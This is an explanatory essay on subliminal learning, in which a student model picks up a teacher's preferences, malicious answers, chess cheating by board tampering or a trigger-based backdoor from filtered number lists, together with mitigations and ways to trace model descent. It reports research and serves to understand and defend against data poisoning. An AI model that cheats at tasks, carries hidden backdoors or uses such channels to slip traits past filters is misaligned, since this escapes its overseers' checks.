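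## Models trained on the output of other models

Suppose the company has retrained model A on the 19,997 true examples. This doesn't change model B or the 100,000 examples from the old A that B was trained on. To clean B, the company has to generate replacement examples with the new A and retrain B on them.

Some of the old examples may state the false cost, and a search for "590" would find those. Others may put pump repairs slightly too high, which B can learn even if no single example looks wrong. Experiments since 2025 have shown that a model's traits can also pass to another model through text on an unrelated subject.

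To tell that B is affected, the company needs to know which saved version of A wrote each example, which examples went into B's training, and which weights B started from. If the log records only "model A" as the author, nobody can separate the old version's examples from the new version's.

If the company also saved A's prompts and random choices, early cutoff could apply, because any example that the new A reproduced word for word would not need replacing. But even a small change in weights usually alters some wording. And if B also learned from A's probabilities for each token, matching text would not be enough to keep an example.

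### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues posted a study of what they called subliminal learning, which *Nature* published in 2026. The basic experiment runs as follows:

1. Give a model a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, such as "You love owls." This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers. In an example from Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, the teacher receives 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 and continues with 654, 823, 571, 298, 436.
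3. Discard any reply that contains something other than numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. This copy is the student.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

The student often names the teacher's preferred animal. Researchers usually train a control student on lists from a teacher without that preference, to check that training on numbers alone does not cause the change.

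The table shows results from two later studies, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026). All the students trained only on numbers.

| Teacher's trait | Student | Before training | After training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers owls | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.1% | 30.7% | Liu and colleagues |
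| Prefers whales | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6% | 48.1% | |
| Gives malicious answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 29.5% | |
| Prefers owls | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 17.8% | |
| Gives malicious answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.6% | |
| Cheats at chess | Qwen3.6-27B | 10.9% | 58.3% | Dubiński and colleagues |

Results for the animals varied widely between runs. The whale figure has a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points.

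In the chess test, the model plays against a chess engine and can win only by tampering with the game, such as by overwriting the board. Control students, whose teachers had not been steered towards cheating, cheated in at most 7.3% of games.

Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a backdoor. Their teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on its lists of numbers answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the others. These students, like the chess students, learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token. A student trained on only the numbers needed 50 times as many lists, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17%.

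*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) maps how a teacher's preference can appear in the student as a different, related preference. A test for the teacher's exact preference could therefore miss the one the student inherited.

### Why one small step leads towards the teacher

Cloud, Le and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the subject of the data need not matter. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate its core in terms of derivatives. Let the teacher and student start from the same weights, and let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the table of derivatives that shows how the outputs on the student's training inputs respond to each weight. If Δ is small,

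teacher's outputs − student's outputs ≈ JΔ

The student takes a gradient step to close this gap. With a squared-error loss and step size η, the step is

ηJᵀJΔ

Multiplying the step by Δ shows whether it goes in the teacher's direction:

Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

A squared length is never negative, so a small enough step cannot move the student away from the teacher. It moves the student towards the teacher whenever JΔ is not zero, whatever the training data is about. If the teacher acquired its trait through one small gradient step on some loss, the student's step lowers that loss too.

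A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Both weights start at 0, and a controls the trait. When the model writes numbers, its output is a + b. Giving the teacher the trait raises its a to 1, so its output becomes 1. The student trains only to match that output. With a step size of 0.1, its first step moves both weights to 0.1. If training continues, both settle at 0.5, so the student ends up with half the trait without training on it.

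A student from a different base model might have the number output b − a. Training it to match the teacher's output of 1 moves a to −0.5, the opposite of the trait. The theorem does not cover this student because it and the teacher have different starting points.

The theorem also covers only the first step of training. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested many steps, using a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs. They trained the teacher to recognise digits, and the student only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on random noise. The student still recognised 55% of digits, compared with about 10% for guessing.

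On average, the student's steps pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition, but they did so 78% of the time. When Kitkana and Arora removed that small component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still copied the spare outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the component caused the transfer in this network.

Transfer can still be close to zero if the training outputs contain little information about the trait. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to classify digits correctly but to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing. Students with the same starting point learned only from its digit outputs. Students built as convolutional networks, a standard design for images, did not learn the confusion. In a simpler, narrow network, the student made the mistake about 41% as often as its teacher, and the effect shrank as the network grew wider.

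### Many weak examples

Liu and colleagues measured how strongly each list of numbers reflects the teacher's bias:

G = log P(list, given the biased prompt) − average log P(list, given neutral prompts)

They proved that the average G of a biased teacher's lists cannot be negative, and that it is positive if the prompt changes what the teacher writes. But a single list's G only weakly predicts how training on that list moves the student along the trait's direction, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. When they grouped the lists by G and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between G and the total movement was between 0.77 and 0.85.

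The signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier work on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers across the teacher's replies sharply reduced transfer, so order seems to matter more in some models than in others.

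### Changing the base model

The company could train B from a different base model than A's. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers generated by a malicious Qwen teacher, 45% of the students' answers were malicious, but with teachers from other model families the rate was at most 0.4%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

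Tang and colleagues looked for weaker effects by training thousands of students under many settings. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
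| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer does occur between different models, but it is usually small. The largest rise between Pythia models with different starting weights and data order was 61 points. However, the strongest results often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary text.

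Using a different base model for the student protects much less when the student copies the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text and adjust their token probabilities towards the teacher's. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In the main comparison, students that shared the teacher's base model did not consistently pick up the preference more readily. The teacher's probabilities for animal names carried much of the signal, although no animal names appeared in the text. Removing those names from the loss eliminated almost all transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

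Training on ordinary prose is also riskier than training on numbers. Feng and colleagues describe phantom transfer, in which a teacher model answers everyday instructions and filters remove any visible sign of its preference. The preference can still pass between model families, probably because faint traces of it remain in the wording.

For the repair company, a new base model would make hidden transfer less likely. But B would still learn any inflated repair costs stated in A's examples, because any capable student model can learn those.

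### Is the effect narrow or weak?

Most experiments concern simple preferences. According to a press notice from Nature Asia, the original researchers listed this as a limitation. The chess and backdoor results show that more complex behaviour can transfer too, but Dubiński and colleagues present them only as proof that it is possible. They don't know how much transfer happens in commercial training.

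They also tested whether a skill the student lacks can transfer. They trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network, then trained the student on unrelated text from that teacher, along with the teacher's probabilities. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always giving the average, the teacher scored 0.92, the student 0.38 and a simple linear formula 0.27. When the student learned from the text alone, it scored 0. A precise fact, such as one pump's repair cost, may be similarly hard to pass on through unrelated text, though nobody has tested that.

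*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that subliminal learning weakens or disappears when researchers change the system prompt between training and testing. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of low-rank fine-tuning. The rank is the number of directions in which each table of weights can change.

Feng and colleagues found that LoRA rank affects how readily a student model picks up a teacher's preference, but that the transfer can also occur without LoRA. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trainable did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, both kinds of student acquired a strong preference for cats. Penalizing large weight changes also increased transfer, although this normally keeps a model close to its original behaviour.

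A dataset can therefore seem harmless in one training run and pass on a trait in another. Even if B showed no sign of A's faults after full fine-tuning on a small sample, the same examples could pass on those faults in low-rank fine-tuning or in a larger run.

### Reducing hidden transfer

*Liminal training* adds a penalty when the student's token probabilities move away from the base model's. The penalty is strongest during the first pass through the data and then fades. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested it on five models in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*.

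*Corridor regularization*, from Liu and colleagues, uses a set of test answers to track how far the student has moved in a known trait's direction and penalises movement outside a narrow range.

| Method | Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liminal training | Average rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal, number data | 3.0 points | 0.2 points |
| | The same, mathematical reasoning data | 3.3 points | 0.9 points |
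| | The same, reasoning data, Gemma-3-4B only | 13.3 points | 4.1 points |
| Corridor regularization | Malicious answers, Qwen | 29.5% | 6.4% |
| | Preference for dogs, Qwen (10.3% before training) | 28.9% | 13.6% |

Liminal training does not require knowing the trait, but it can slow useful learning. Llama's gain in mathematics fell from 34.8 to 27.5 percentage points. In Kitkana and Arora's digit network, it mostly delayed the transfer, and final accuracy fell only from 55% to 49%. Liminal training limits changes in probabilities, mainly at the start of training. Feng and colleagues instead penalised changes in weights throughout training on number lists, which may explain why their penalties increased transfer while liminal training succeeded with language models.

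Rewording the data is less reliable. Earlier work found that paraphrasing destroys the signal, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. But when Yanagisawa and colleagues paraphrased the prompts, many students still acquired the trait.

Corridor regularization requires the operator to know which trait to look for. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes STIFLE, a method that searches for an unknown trait. STIFLE uses one teacher model to generate datasets for several tasks and trains a separate student on each. It then looks for a direction in which all the students' weights moved by a similar amount.

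For example, suppose three students moved 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 units in the direction of a trait, and 2, 6 and 10 units in the direction of a useful skill. The average movement is larger for the skill, at 6 against 1. Dividing each average by its variance gives

trait: 1 / 0.02 = 50

skill: 6 / 10.67 ≈ 0.56

so the trait now dominates. The operator can exaggerate the movement in the resulting direction to see what it does. In the tests, a strongly exaggerated version made models mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting the right amount of the movement removed the preference with little effect on the tasks.

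Egan and colleagues point out that the method always returns a direction, even when no hidden trait exists. If the company applied it to A, the strongest consistent direction might reflect what A had correctly learned from the true notes. The method could also miss a trait that appears only under certain conditions, such as a backdoor. The experiments used only one model, and all the traits were animal preferences.

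### Searching, tracing and unlearning

In the experiments with number lists, searching B's training data for owls, French or chess would find nothing, because the filters had already removed everything but numbers. Training-data attribution would also struggle if thousands of lists each contributed a little, because no small set of them would explain the trait. An operator who wanted B to unlearn the trait would have to choose a forget set, and the only safe choice might be all of the teacher's output.

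Tracing lineage between whole models still works, because B is in the false note's closure whatever A's examples contain. The company therefore knows it has to test or retrain B.

Inspecting the weights may help with the testing. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify a student's acquired traits from its low-rank weight update, using directions for words computed from the base model. The method does not need the student's training data, so it could be useful if the company had already deleted A's examples.

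### Inferring descent without a record

Suppose another firm publishes a model, C, and the repair company suspects that C learned from A. If C is a fine-tuned copy of A, its weights will usually be close to A's. If C started from other weights and learned only from A's text, comparing weights will not reveal the connection. The two models' weights can also be close because both started from the same public model, even if C never trained on A's output.

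The company could instead check whether C shares A's unusual behaviour. Experiments by Tang and colleagues give an idea of the error rates, although they were not designed as a descent test. A test that flagged any student showing the teacher's preference more strongly than every control would have caught 97% of students from the teacher's own model but only 14% of those with a different architecture. When the researchers shuffled the labels on treated and control students, chance alone could put about 4% above that threshold.

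Suppose the company applies such a test to 1,000 published models, 10 of which learned from A. Even at the 97% rate, the test would catch about 10 descendants and wrongly flag about 40 other models, so only one in five flagged models would be a descendant of A. At the 14% rate, it would catch one or two descendants. An outsider would probably do worse, because these figures depend on knowing the trait and having matching control models.

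A planted marker would be better evidence. Before releasing A's output, the company could train A to give a harmless but very strange answer to one obscure question. An unrelated model would almost never give the same answer. But C's developers might filter out the marker or never collect the relevant text, so its absence from C's answers would prove little.

Written records of descent can also be wrong. A published set of Pythia models was supposed to include versions with different random starting weights. Tang and colleagues had to train new versions after discovering that the published ones did not use different starting seeds. Anyone who had relied on the labels could have mistaken transfer between models with the same starting weights for transfer between unrelated models. Saving a hash of the starting weights with each model would help catch such mistakes.

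### Published weights

If the company had published A's weights, it could take down the download page but could not recall copies already downloaded. People may have fine-tuned them, compressed them, combined them with other models or used them to generate training data, often on private computers. The company could publish a hash of the affected file, which would identify exact copies but not altered ones.

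The company could also release the retrained A. Each user would then have to repeat their fine-tuning on the new version, which they can do only if they kept their data and are willing to do the work. The company can also ask any users it can identify to delete their copies.

Copies of A also share a starting point, and hidden traits pass most easily through text between models that share one. An owner might fine-tune a copy until it no longer shows an unwanted trait, then train it on answers from somebody else's uncorrected copy. The trait could then return, even if none of those answers mentioned it.
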